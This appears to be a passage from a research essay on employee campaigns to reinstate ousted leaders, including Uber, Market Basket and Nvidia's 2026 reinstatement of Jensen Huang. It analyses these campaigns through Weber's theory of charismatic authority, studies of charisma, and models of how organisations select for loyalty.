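Kalanick resigned on June 20, 2017, after months of scandal. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had described sexual harassment at Uber and managers' failure to act on it. Waymo, Google's sister company, had sued Uber, alleging theft of self-driving technology, and reporters had revealed software that Uber used to evade regulators. Kalanick was already on leave when five large investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, demanded that he resign.

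Within days of Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber's chief executive, more than 1,000 employees had signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in an operational role. They said his energy and knowledge were essential to the company. Uber had at least 12,000 employees, not counting drivers, so fewer than one in ten had signed.

The Uber employees' campaign was weak mainly because they asked for Travis Kalanick's return without stopping work. Cars kept running and customers kept paying, so the board lost nothing by delaying. Even a walkout by all the signatories might not have disrupted the business quickly, because the drivers were not on staff and the app could run for some time without new features. The signatories also had no joint job offer from another company, unlike OpenAI's employees, whom Microsoft offered to hire.

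The employees also faced opposing pressure from outside the company. Many customers had deleted the app earlier that year in protest at Uber's conduct. The investors had votes and could make it harder for Uber to raise the money it needed to cover losses of billions of dollars a year. Kalanick had also agreed to resign, so the employees were asking the board to undo a decision that was formally his own.

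Kalanick kept his board seat and a large block of votes, and that September he used his rights under an earlier agreement to appoint two more directors. These powers gave him more influence over Uber than the petition did, but not enough to get his job back. In November Uber disclosed that hackers had taken data on 57 million users and drivers in 2016, while he was chief executive, and that the company had paid them $100,000 and kept the theft secret. The petition's signatories did not have this information when they defended his leadership.

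### Conditions that went with success

| | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | NVC Lighting, 2012 | Arm China, 2020–22 | Uber, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Why the leader went** | Resisted the board's oversight | Resisted oversight; suspected of planning a walkout | Resigned citing health; investors questioned his outside dealings | Undisclosed conflicts of interest | Scandals; investors demanded it |
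| **What staff did** | Six-week walkout | No large action | Strike of almost two weeks | Open letter | Petition |
| **Cost to the company** | More than 90% of sales | Little visible | Lost production and supplies | Almost two years of disputed control | Little from the petition |
| **Outside pressure** | Customers, suppliers and politicians, for him | Publicity campaign for him; majority owners against | Suppliers and distributors, for him | Arm and investors, against him | Investors and some customers, against him |
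| **Outcome** | Bought out his rivals and returned | Stayed out | Returned in stages | Kept control until 2022 | Stayed out |
| **What emerged later** | Judge found he was behind the walkout | Court upheld the dismissal | Convicted of misusing company funds | Lawsuits continued | Data theft kept secret on his watch |

Two of the campaigns brought a leader back, Market Basket's in 2014 and NVC's in 2012. In both, staff stopped work that the owners could not quickly replace, and suppliers joined them, as did shoppers at Market Basket and distributors at NVC. The jobs participants did seem to have mattered more than their number. About 2% of Market Basket's workforce was enough to stop deliveries, whereas a larger share of Uber's signed a petition without effect.

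Formal power mattered too, although it's less clear how much. Demoulas's side of the family already owned almost half of Market Basket in 2014 and could borrow enough to buy the rest. Allen Wu didn't need a strike because he held the company seal. But Kalanick still lost his job at Uber despite having a large block of votes.

After Demoulas and Wu Changjiang returned, shareholders who had first helped them win control removed them, and this time the staff did not bring them back. A staff campaign may therefore entrench a leader only while the majority owners support that leader.

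These conclusions are tentative because they rest on four famous cases, which are a poor sample. Most staff petitions to reinstate a dismissed manager probably fail without press coverage, so the well-known ones make such campaigns look more effective than they are. But some campaigns succeed before the manager is dismissed, so there is no dismissal to report. In July 2013 Market Basket's directors met to consider removing Demoulas. Nearly every store director had written to warn them against it, and more than 1,000 of his supporters stood outside the meeting. The directors limited his powers but left him in the job for another eleven months.

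## Nvidia in November 2026: staff, investors and a president

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and led it for 33 years, during which it became the dominant supplier of chips for training and running AI models. He resigned on November 12, 2026, and the board brought him back 11 days later. Employees had petitioned for his return, as OpenAI's had for Altman's, and thousands had apparently signed. Nvidia's directors held out against the petition and gave way only after a steep fall in the share price and a public request from President Donald Trump.

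### The affair and the resignation

In early November, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him, and that American intelligence suspected her of targeting him for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over possible export-control violations.

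The board opened an inquiry, and Nvidia published an email in which Huang admitted the affair to staff, apologised and promised to cooperate, as Lilly recounts in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (2026). At that stage the directors still said they had confidence in him. Reports of another relationship followed, with an employee who worked directly under him.

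On November 12 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. It gave no reason and did not mention the inquiry, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became chairman.

Most of Nvidia's directors were early investors or longtime associates of Huang, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia staff push board to reinstate Jensen Huang following resignation*. Such ties might lead directors to protect a founder, but the scandal had coincided with a fall of about a trillion dollars in Nvidia's market value, and Huang had no special class of shares that would let him vote them out.

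Nvidia's employees knew more than OpenAI's had in 2023, because they could read the press reports and Huang had admitted the affair. But nobody had told them why he had to leave when the inquiry had barely begun.

### Staff messages and the petition

Before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer asked the directors, through an internal "suggestion box", to share the inquiry's findings with staff and formally ask employees whether he should stay. The post drew more than 1,600 comments, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). "If you believe in the mission, bring back THE boss," one person wrote. Another employee emailed the whole company to say that if America failed Huang, "then this world does not deserve" him.

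It is unclear how many of the comments called for his return. The Jerusalem Post reported that most did, while Wired said only that "several" asked the directors to find a way. Even if each of the 1,600 comments came from a different person, the commenters would make up less than 4% of Nvidia's staff.

A public petition called "Stand with Jensen" reached far more people. Its anonymous organisers described themselves as current and former employees, partners and shareholders. CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes their argument that Huang "may have been forced out without due process". They wanted the board to reinstate him during an independent investigation, unless the directors could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. They also asked the directors to publish the investigation's scope and timetable, explain their concerns and evidence,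 and let Huang respond before a final decision. They objected mostly to the procedure, and their demands were milder than those of OpenAI's staff, who had also called for their directors to resign.

On Sunday evening, November 15, the campaign's website listed more than 7,500 signatories as current employees, or about 18% of a workforce of roughly 42,000. By Monday morning the figure was almost 9,000 (21%). By Friday it was 10,000 (24%), according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

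Nobody verified these figures. Signatories stated their own affiliations, and the website said it had not checked them. The true number could be lower if outsiders posed as staff, or higher if some employees signed only as shareholders. But even if the figures are accurate, 24% is far below the 97% who signed at OpenAI. Growth had also slowed sharply, from about 1,500 claimed employees overnight to only about 1,000 in the next four days. Many who did not sign may still have wanted Huang back, but the petition was not on course to include a majority of the staff.

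The petition also came mainly from outsiders. On November 15, people who said they were employees made up about 5% of the more than 150,000 signatories, while more than 80,000 people, over half, had signed as shareholders. Elon Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips, also signed. By Monday morning, the total had passed 170,000.

### Did staff threaten to resign?

Evertiq's list of the petition's demands includes no threat to resign or stop work. The closest thing to a threat was an internal letter to the board and senior executives, which Borja reported on November 17 in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* (2026). The writer warned that talent at Nvidia was "now contemplating departing". This employee was predicting what colleagues might do, whereas OpenAI's staff had signed a statement that they themselves might leave.

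At least one employee, robotics engineer Darrell Dai, did resign in protest at Huang's departure. He said that Huang's leadership and the culture Huang had helped create were key reasons he had stayed at Nvidia. After Huang returned, Dai wrote that he "may have moved too quickly" and suggested he was open to coming back, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's departure* (2026). Dai gave up his job out of loyalty, which signing a petition did not require.

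Wired found that work at Nvidia carried on as usual in the week of the resignation. A threat of mass departure would have been hard to believe, because no company could easily hire 42,000 people the way Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's 770.

### The board's refusal and reversal

On November 15 the Financial Times reported that Huang had discussed a comeback with confidants, and one ally described putting together a "war room", according to Slashdot's *Should Jensen Huang Return as Nvidia's CEO?* (2026). That week Huang wrote online that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked. But on November 17 Jones said on Nvidia's earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

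Nvidia's shares then fell sharply, and other AI stocks fell with them. Some investors feared that Nvidia's investments in and support for other AI companies could weaken or collapse without Huang, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, which he thought would be best for the company and the country. The next day the directors voted unanimously to make Huang chief executive, president and a director again. Kress returned to her finance job, and Jones remained chairman.

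Trump took much of the credit. He told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important," and that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". He said he had spoken to Huang on Sunday. He would not say whether he had called into the directors' meeting, but claimed he was "represented at the board" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on Monday, at $165.57. That implies a Friday close of about $124, roughly half of October's record of $239.24. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5% on Monday.

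### Why the directors changed their minds

The petition alone did not persuade the directors. It already had almost 9,000 employee signatures when they refused on November 17, and the claimed total reached 10,000 by the end of the week. Over the next six days, the main changes were in the share price and Trump's involvement.

The fall in the share price gave the directors a strong reason to reconsider, because they owe a duty to the company and its shareholders. Monday's jump suggests that investors valued Huang's return at about $41 a share, but that probably overstates the value they placed on Huang himself, because they had also just learned that the Trump administration wanted him in the job and saw no security problem. That is good news for a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China.

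Nvidia's account supports a good part of Trump's claim. The company said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The directors may have had doubts about security that the officials settled. They may also have thought it unwise to defy an administration that controls Nvidia's export licences. Both may be true, and only the directors know how much each counted. But the board acted within a day of Trump's post, so he very probably determined the timing and may well have decided the outcome. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* describes the return as "orchestrated" by Trump.

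Employees' support probably made Huang's return easier, but there is little sign that it forced the board to reinstate him. The directors would have found it harder to bring back someone most of the staff were known to dislike, and Jones listed employees among those who would benefit from the decision. The petition may also have encouraged Huang's allies to keep trying after the board's refusal.

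### Dissent inside Nvidia

*Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ* (Freedman, 2026) reported that hundreds of employees filled several levels of the Santa Clara headquarters to applaud Huang on his return and chant his name. It also reported that one anonymous engineer told Yahoo Finance this was "the worst outcome", because staff had "already paid the price of his departure" and were still "working for a jerk". That price presumably included the fall in the value of their shares.

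Some employees had objected before the board's decision, in internal messages that Wired saw. One wondered how comfortable it would be to work somewhere that did not take such affairs extremely seriously. Another wrote, "If Jensen comes back, I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader, wrote on LinkedIn under his own name about both the case for a second chance and the danger of making exceptions for powerful people, and concluded that he had no clear answer.

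These messages appear in Landymore (2026), an openly hostile article. Landymore is "certain" that there is more discontent at Nvidia than outsiders can see. That is plausible, but a handful of quotations cannot establish it.

Public statements are a particularly poor guide to how many employees objected. In the hours after the resignation, Wired found about two dozen LinkedIn posts by employees supporting Huang and none supporting his departure. But LinkedIn posts show their authors' names, and anyone who publicly welcomed his departure risked annoying colleagues, and Huang himself if he came back. Nvidia's "one team" culture leaves little room for open criticism, and the New York Times reported that Huang had berated employees in front of colleagues. Some of the public support may therefore be preference falsification.

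Anonymous comments are better evidence, because commenters have less reason to pretend. Many people backed Huang anonymously too, so fear cannot explain all of his support. But people who comment on an internal post are not a representative sample, and they may doubt that they are anonymous. After November 23, critics also had less reason to speak, because the decision had gone against them and Huang was running the company again.

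### Criticism and defence of the decision

Corporate governance experts said the reversal undermined the board's credibility and cast doubt on its commitment to enforcing Nvidia's own rules, and one said it showed a "lack of courage" (CBS News, *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). Newton, who had already blamed the scandal on Silicon Valley's "cult of the founder", had welcomed the board's earlier resistance in *Jensen wants to come back* (2026).

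The government's assurances covered national security and unlawful conduct, but not the important separate question of how Huang used his authority in his relationships with employees. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that on this question the board said only that it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". The board also acted before its own inquiry had finished.

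Huang's defenders thought keeping him out was riskier. The investment analyst Dan Ives said the board "had no choice". Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, said that everyone in technology thought the directors had made a huge mistake, and that the directors were "not in tech". He was wrong about at least one director, Jones, who had run Synopsys.

Musk was more specific, writing that many of Nvidia's deals with suppliers were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that the company would lose some of them without Huang. If he was right, the directors had a good business reason to bring Huang back. But they had also let Nvidia become so dependent on him that removing him was dangerous whatever he had done, which entrenched him without giving him extra votes.

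### The investigations so far

Nvidia says that its internal investigation is continuing and that Huang has promised to cooperate. It has also formed a board committee to oversee national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance officer. The committee should help the directors show that they are monitoring a central risk, which Boeing's board struggled to do.

Huang answered House committees' questions under oath for 12 hours on December 1. He said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export laws and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

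The fullest account of the session is *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), from the Republicans who run the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They say Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. They also say that Alice Huang had unmonitored access, at least once in China, to a phone and a computer holding sensitive company information. If that is accurate, it was a security lapse whether or not she was a spy, and employees who signed the petition in mid-November probably didn't know about it.

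The testimony also raises doubts about the assurances the board relied on. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang told the committees that federal investigators had not questioned anyone from Nvidia about his situation (ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). The government may have had other sources, but earlier in November the attorney general had said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy.

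Congress is now examining Trump's intervention as well as Huang's conduct. Huang was due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves chip exports, is due to give an interview on December 17. Meeks, who is in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee when Democrats take control of the House in January, plans to question Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

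## How a founder's personal authority forms and becomes permanent

Nvidia's board could end Jensen Huang's legal authority in a day, but it couldn't stop employees from regarding him as their leader. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished authority that comes with an office from authority that followers grant to a person. He also explained how personal authority can become permanent.

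### Why people obey

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of Weber (1922), lists several reasons why people obey commands, including habit, affection, self-interest and principle. Weber thought that even together, these could not reliably sustain a system of rule. Rulers therefore also encourage the belief that they have a right to command, and he identified three grounds for that belief.

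Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey an official only in matters the rules assign to that official. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief because the chief holds the position by long custom, which also limits what the chief may ask. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe in that person's heroism, insight or exemplary character.

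Charismatic authority lasts as long as followers believe in the leader, whatever a board decides. Emmett Shear had legal authority during his brief time in charge of OpenAI, but most of the staff wanted to work for Sam Altman. They were not necessarily devoted to Altman, since Weber warned that whole groups may fake loyalty out of self-interest.

### Recognition, proof and disciples

Weber's definition of charisma depends on whether followers believe a leader has exceptional gifts, not on whether the leader really has them. He therefore put admired heroes and possible swindlers in the same category.

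Followers create a leader's charisma by recognising it, but the leader treats that recognition as a duty they owe. A prophet, for example, claims that people who resist the mission are failing in their duty to recognise it. In a company where staff see the founder this way, an engineer who questions a plan may seem to lack commitment, even if the engineer is right.

Charismatic leaders must keep proving themselves. Weber expected their authority to disappear if they went without success for long, especially if their followers stopped benefiting. He gave the example of Chinese emperors, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a drought, flood or defeat.

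The leader chooses his staff, who are disciples, for their own inspiring qualities rather than for technical training. They have no ranks, careers, salaries or fixed duties, and they live on gifts or booty. The leader intervenes wherever he likes. Since there are no general rules, a disciple who thinks the leader is wrong has nothing to appeal to.

### Routinization

Weber thought charisma in this pure form could exist only at the beginning of a movement. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts indefinitely, but most followers eventually want a family, an income and a secure position. The leader's staff want these most, because they have the most to lose if the movement breaks up. As a result, charismatic authority turns into lasting rules, offices and interests, a process Weber called routinization.

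The pressure becomes obvious when the leader dies or leaves. Weber described six ways to settle the succession, and most have a rough equivalent in companies.

| How the successor emerges | One of Weber's examples | Rough equivalent in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Followers look for someone with the right signs | The Dalai Lama | Directors search for another visionary |
| An oracle or lots decide | Saul, in ancient Israel | None |
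| The leader names someone | Roman dictators | The founder picks the next chief executive |
| The leader's staff name someone | Bishops | Senior executives agree on a colleague |
| The family inherits | Indian castes | Arthur T. Demoulas's plan for his son or daughter to run Market Basket |
| A ritual gives the power to whoever holds the office | Anointed priests | The respect that any new chief executive receives |

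Routinization continues after the succession. The staff set tests for newcomers and secure lasting rights to their own positions. Weber's examples include benefices (rights to an income, such as rice rents) and fiefs (grants of land or powers in return for service). In *Economy and Society* (1978, a later translation), Weber notes that this usually causes conflict, because some people still feel bound to the leader personally while others defend the new offices.

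### Founder control as routinized charisma

In most of Weber's examples, routinization makes authority outlast the person who first held it. Founders with extra-vote shares instead make their own authority permanent while they are still in charge. Investors may accept weak voting rights because they believe in the founder's gifts. That belief depends on continued success, but the founder's extra votes remain even if the success stops.

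In Weber's work, the closest parallel to a founder whose shares carry extra votes is the hereditary monarch, whose right to rule no longer depends on followers' recognition and who may have no charisma at all. If the comparison holds, extra votes remove what Weber saw as the main check on charismatic leaders, the need to keep proving themselves. A founder who also chooses the directors is choosing the people who judge whether the company is still succeeding.

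Early employees resemble disciples whose positions have become secure. They often have senior jobs, valuable equity and the prestige of having been there at the start. They keep their equity if the founder goes, but they may lose their influence, as Demoulas's lieutenants did at Market Basket. They therefore have good reason to protect the founder even if they no longer admire him. Anthropic's plan is closer to Weber's description of disciples taking over the leader's powers, because seven co-founders would share the controlling votes.

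Founder stories help sustain belief in the founder once a company is too large for most employees to know them. Market Basket's celebration of the walkout's tenth anniversary, for example, would have told the story to employees who had joined since. Stories may also make a founder seem more impressive by leaving out the years of work, much of it by other people. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, participants judged an executive who had succeeded through vision to be more charismatic than one who had succeeded through hard work.

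*Charismatic Entrainment* (Wieser, Luedicke and Hemetsberger, 2021) applies Weber's ideas to a living founder, Heinrich Staudinger of the Austrian shoe company Waldviertler. It draws on material about him, his customers and the media, collected over four and a half years that included several crises. Staudinger described a world divided into opposing camps and took large personal risks to show that he meant it. Customers defended him in public, and critics ended up strengthening his authority by keeping the conflict going. The study covers one shoemaker and its customers, so it is only suggestive about engineers at a technology company, but it raises the possibility that a board's attempt to remove a founder could make the founder more charismatic.

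### Where the comparison is poor

Weber regarded the ordinary modern business owner as the "first official" of the enterprise rather than as a prophet, and wrote that such owners keep its assets separate from their private wealth. A technology company has a charter, contracts and salaries almost from its first day, so legal authority comes first and the founder's charisma develops within it. This is roughly the reverse of the order Weber described.

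Legal authority can also prevail over personal authority, as it did against Demoulas in 2025. Employees can leave for a competitor and investors can sell their shares, but a prophet's disciples may have nowhere comparable to go.

Pay also makes Weber's theory harder to apply to technology companies, because they pay very well and pure charisma, as he defined it, involves rejecting a regular income. One could compare start-up equity to booty, which a warrior's followers could seek in Weber's account. But his theory isn't needed to explain why employees defend a founder to protect their equity.

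Weber's account of officials fits some employees better. He thought modern officials are loyal to an impersonal purpose rather than to a person, but that a church, party or enterprise can take the place of a personal master. That sounds a lot like commitment to a company's mission.

Weber expected real organisations to mix his types of authority, so these differences don't refute him. But they make it easy to see charisma in almost any popular founder, which is why researchers have tried to measure it.

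### Attempts to measure charisma

Researchers who study charisma disagree about what they are measuring. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) found that 74% of the articles they reviewed cited Weber, but that most definitions were vague or circular. Defining charisma as the ability to have extraordinary effects on followers, for example, makes it true by definition that charismatic leaders have such effects. Questionnaires have a related problem. Employees may rate a leader as more charismatic because they know the company is doing well.

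Antonakis and colleagues propose defining charisma by what the leader does, as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". Researchers can then count metaphors, moral appeals and similar techniques in a speech without measuring the audience's response. Under this definition a person can be charismatic and have no followers, which would make no sense to Weber. *A follower-centric perspective on charismatic leadership*, a review of research, stays closer to Weber by defining charisma as something that begins in the eyes of followers and then spreads among them.

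The signalling approach has since produced some evidence that charisma reflects ability. *Charisma is a costly signal* (Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether intelligent people find these signals easier to produce, and found a strong correlation between intelligence and charismatic signalling among 1,998 members of the public, 134 public service leaders and 41 American presidents. Employees impressed by a founder's speeches may therefore be responding to real ability, though an intelligent founder is not necessarily honest.

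Howell and Shamir (2005), in *The role of followers in the charismatic leadership process*, distinguish a personalised relationship, in which followers identify with the leader as an individual, from a socialised one, in which they identify with the group and the values the leader expresses. They suggest that people with an unclear sense of who they are will tend to form personalised relationships. The distinction matters for oversight because followers who identify with the values have a standard by which to judge the leader. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common either relationship is.

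Charisma seems to affect what outsiders and boards will give a leader more than it affects company performance. For *CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance*, Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues asked heads of finance and human resources at Fortune 500 companies to rate their chief executives, and compared the ratings with ten years of data. The more charismatic executives were paid more, but their companies did not perform better. Charisma was related to shareholder value only in highly uncertain conditions. The sample was 59 companies, according to the University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002).

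Flynn and Staw (2004), in *Lend me your wallets*, found that shares in companies with charismatic leaders rose more than shares in comparable companies, even after they accounted for differences in performance. The gap was wider in hard economic times. A rising share price can itself make a leader look charismatic, so they ran an experiment that varied how prominent the leader's charisma was and how likely the company was to recover. Appeals from a charismatic leader increased support in the experiment as well.

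Charisma also sways professionals. *CEO charisma biases financial analysts* (2009) summarises a study by Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi of the language that new chief executives used. When charismatic language was one standard deviation higher, analysts' recommendations were about a tenth of a point higher, and chief executives who projected charisma often led analysts to make forecasting errors. The effect on recommendations is small, but it appeared among people who are paid to be sceptical and don't work for the person they are assessing.

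*The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) is the research closest to the problem of silent employees. Several hundred people at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland responded to descriptions of different leaders, according to the University of Cambridge. Followers of charismatic leaders held back their emotions, whereas followers of leaders who paid attention to them as individuals tended to express theirs. In one experiment, people with a highly charismatic imaginary boss held back their emotions whether things had gone well or badly for them, according to TED's *The dark side of charisma*.

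Menges infers from other research that holding back emotions takes mental effort, which leaves people less able to scrutinise what the leader says. In a separate experiment, 100 people watched actors give a charismatic or a neutral speech. Those who saw the charismatic version remembered less of it but were no worse at noticing false statements, so awe may make employees show less emotion without making them easier to deceive.

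### Does failure destroy charisma?

If Weber was right that charisma needs continued success, a founder's hold over employees should weaken when the company does badly. In the best test of a similar idea, *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?*, Jacquart and Antonakis argued that people judge leaders by results when the results are clear, and rely on charisma when they are not.

They first looked at the 24 American presidential elections from 1916 to 2008. Two graduate students counted charismatic techniques in the candidates' acceptance speeches, with the names removed. A standard forecasting model based on the economy and incumbency predicted the right winner in 17 elections, and adding charisma raised this to 21. All four additional correct predictions came from the 13 elections that the standard model had predicted would be close. Both models were right in the other 11.

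This fits the idea that charisma can't save a leader from clear failure, but 24 elections is a small sample, and adding charisma to the model reduced the average error in the predicted vote only from 2.85 to 2.70 percentage points. For 2012, the standard model predicted that Barack Obama would get 49.1% of the two-party vote, and the researchers' full model predicted 55.5%. He won with 52.0%, so including charisma correctly predicted the winner but made the estimate of his vote slightly less accurate.

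In their second study, an experiment, they showed 717 Americans a four-minute television report on BlueTech, an invented British company. The chief executive was either charismatic or not, and the company's performance was good, unclear or poor. Participants then imagined that they were directors and voted on whether to keep the chief executive. Charisma again mattered most when performance was unclear, but LSE's *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job* adds that it still helped somewhat when performance was clearly poor. The participants were strangers to the chief executive and had no reason to be loyal. Employees who have spent years with a founder may be slower to change their minds, or quicker if they can see more of what went wrong.

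Real companies seldom provide such clear signals. Many people, for example, took the fall in Nvidia's shares as evidence of how much the company needed Huang. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The power and peril of charismatic leadership* recounts how Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork resigned under pressure from investors. Whether a founder keeps his job shows little about whether staff still believe in him when investors force him out or he has enough votes to stay regardless. Wieser and colleagues also note that very few management studies have documented charisma fading into routine in the way Weber described.

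Weber's prediction is also hard to test. If charisma consists of followers' belief, it disappears by definition when they stop believing, and a leader who keeps their belief after a disaster may not have failed "for long" enough. A fair test would have to define failure in advance, for example as three years of losses while competitors prospered, with employees' shares losing most of their value. Researchers would survey the staff anonymously before and after the losses, including those who had left. If most still thought the founder had exceptional gifts, and blamed the losses on bad luck or on the board, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

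## How hiring, ultimatums and dismissals select for loyalty

If doubters resign, lose their jobs or never apply, a founder's workforce becomes more loyal through selection, without anyone changing their mind. A survey of current employees therefore shows little about whether the founder has persuaded anyone, because the people who weren't convinced may have left.

### Schneider's model

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in *The People Make the Place* (1987). In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations whose goals and character suit them, and managers hire the applicants who seem to fit. Employees who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the staff grow more alike. Schneider thought the founder had a lasting influence on this cycle, because the founder sets the first goals and hires the first people. He also warned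 that an organisation full of similar people may fail to adapt when its surroundings change.

Tests of the model have had mixed results. *Do People Make the Place?* examined people with job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. The researchers found only weak support for the idea that different organisations attract different kinds of people.

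Departures may filter people more strongly. *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, 1998) studied 681 people in five organisations and found that some personality differences between organisations and occupations depended on whether employees intended to leave. But people who intend to leave don't always do so, and neither study measured loyalty to a leader.

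### Three rounds of departures

In an invented example, a company of 1,000 people starts with 400 who admire the founder, 400 with no strong opinion and 200 who doubt him. In each round of departures, 5% of the admirers, 20% of the neutral employees and 50% of the doubters leave, and the company hires no replacements.

| | Admirers | Neutral | Doubters | Total | Admirers' share | Doubters' share |
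|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 40% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 380 | 320 | 100 | 800 | 48% | 13% |
| After round 2 | 361 | 256 | 50 | 667 | 54% | 7% |
| After round 3 | 343 | 205 | 25 | 573 | 60% | 4% |

Admirers go from 40% of the workforce to 60%, although there are 57 fewer of them. If the company had dismissed the same number of people at random, each group's share would have stayed about the same.

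The loss of doubters is the bigger problem for a board. At the start, a director who spoke to ten randomly chosen employees would have an 89% chance of meeting at least one doubter. After three rounds, the chance would be 36%. Hiring can make the change permanent. If the founder's reputation puts off sceptical applicants, so that new recruits have the same mix of opinions as the remaining staff, the company could grow back to 1,000 people with only about 44 doubters.

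### Choosing loyalty over competence

Leaders may also select for loyalty deliberately, even if it means appointing less able people. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler appoints a chief adviser, or vizier, who may later have a chance to side with an enemy. Betrayal benefits the vizier if the enemy is strong enough to win and is disastrous for him otherwise. A competent vizier is more dangerous to the ruler because he is better at judging whether the enemy will win.

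Suppose the enemy is strong half the time. Betrayal is worth 10 to the vizier if the enemy wins and −10 if the enemy loses, while staying loyal is worth 4. A vizier who can always judge the enemy's strength will betray the ruler whenever the enemy is strong. One who can't judge it expects betrayal to be worth 0 on average, so he stays loyal, even if he is no fonder of the ruler. Weak rulers have the most to fear from betrayal, so they are the most likely to appoint mediocre advisers. One of the two economists called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). Such a model gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise estimates.

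The dispute at OpenAI suggests how the idea might apply to companies. Most of the case against Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, two able colleagues who knew in detail how he worked. A founder who feared a similar challenge might prefer less perceptive deputies. But a founder with most of the votes, like Musk at SpaceX, has little to fear from perceptive ones. Under the model, Musk therefore has less reason to sacrifice competence there than a founder whose board could easily dismiss him.

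In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes rulers value loyalty even more, because it raises the stakes even as it reduces the threat to them. As a result, better-informed subordinates in the model have no chance to prevent a disastrous decision.

Zakharov (2016) argues in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* that competent subordinates have less reason to be loyal to a ruler, because a successor would want them too. The argument fits companies, since a good engineer can usually find another job. It also implies that an ultimatum may drive out some of the best staff as well as the doubters.

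### Twitter's "extremely hardcore" ultimatum

Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees. On November 3 the company dismissed half of them, including 90% of some infrastructure teams, according to a Fortune (2023) report on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. When Twitter's managers argued that such deep cuts would crash the company, a Tesla engineer helping with the takeover replied, "Elon has asked for this, and this is how he operates." Neowin reported that Twitter then fired employees who had criticised Musk in internal messages and tweets.

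On November 16 Musk sent the remaining staff an email titled "A Fork in the Road". He wrote that they would need to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours at high intensity. The email told them to click "yes" on an online form if they were sure they wanted to be part of the new Twitter (Snopes, 2022). Anyone who hadn't done so by 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day would leave with three months' pay, so people who couldn't decide would leave along with those who refused.

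About 69% of employees clicked yes, according to SuperSummary, a study guide to the biography. *'Hardcore' won't save you* (Prakash, 2022) cites a source at Twitter who said 1,000 to 1,200 people had chosen to leave. Together, these figures imply that 3,200 to 3,900 people received the email and 2,200 to 2,700 stayed. Global Village Space's *Twitter employees quit en masse after Elon Musk's ultimatum* puts the workforce before the email at 2,900, but 31% of that would be about 900 people, fewer than Prakash's source reported leaving.

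| Date | Approximate number of employees |
|---|---|
| Late October 2022, at the takeover | 7,500 |
| November 16, before the ultimatum | 3,200–3,900 (one report: 2,900) |
| November 17, after the deadline | 2,200–2,700 |
| April 2023 | 1,500 |

The April figure comes from Musk, who told the BBC (2023) that Twitter had started with "just under 8,000".

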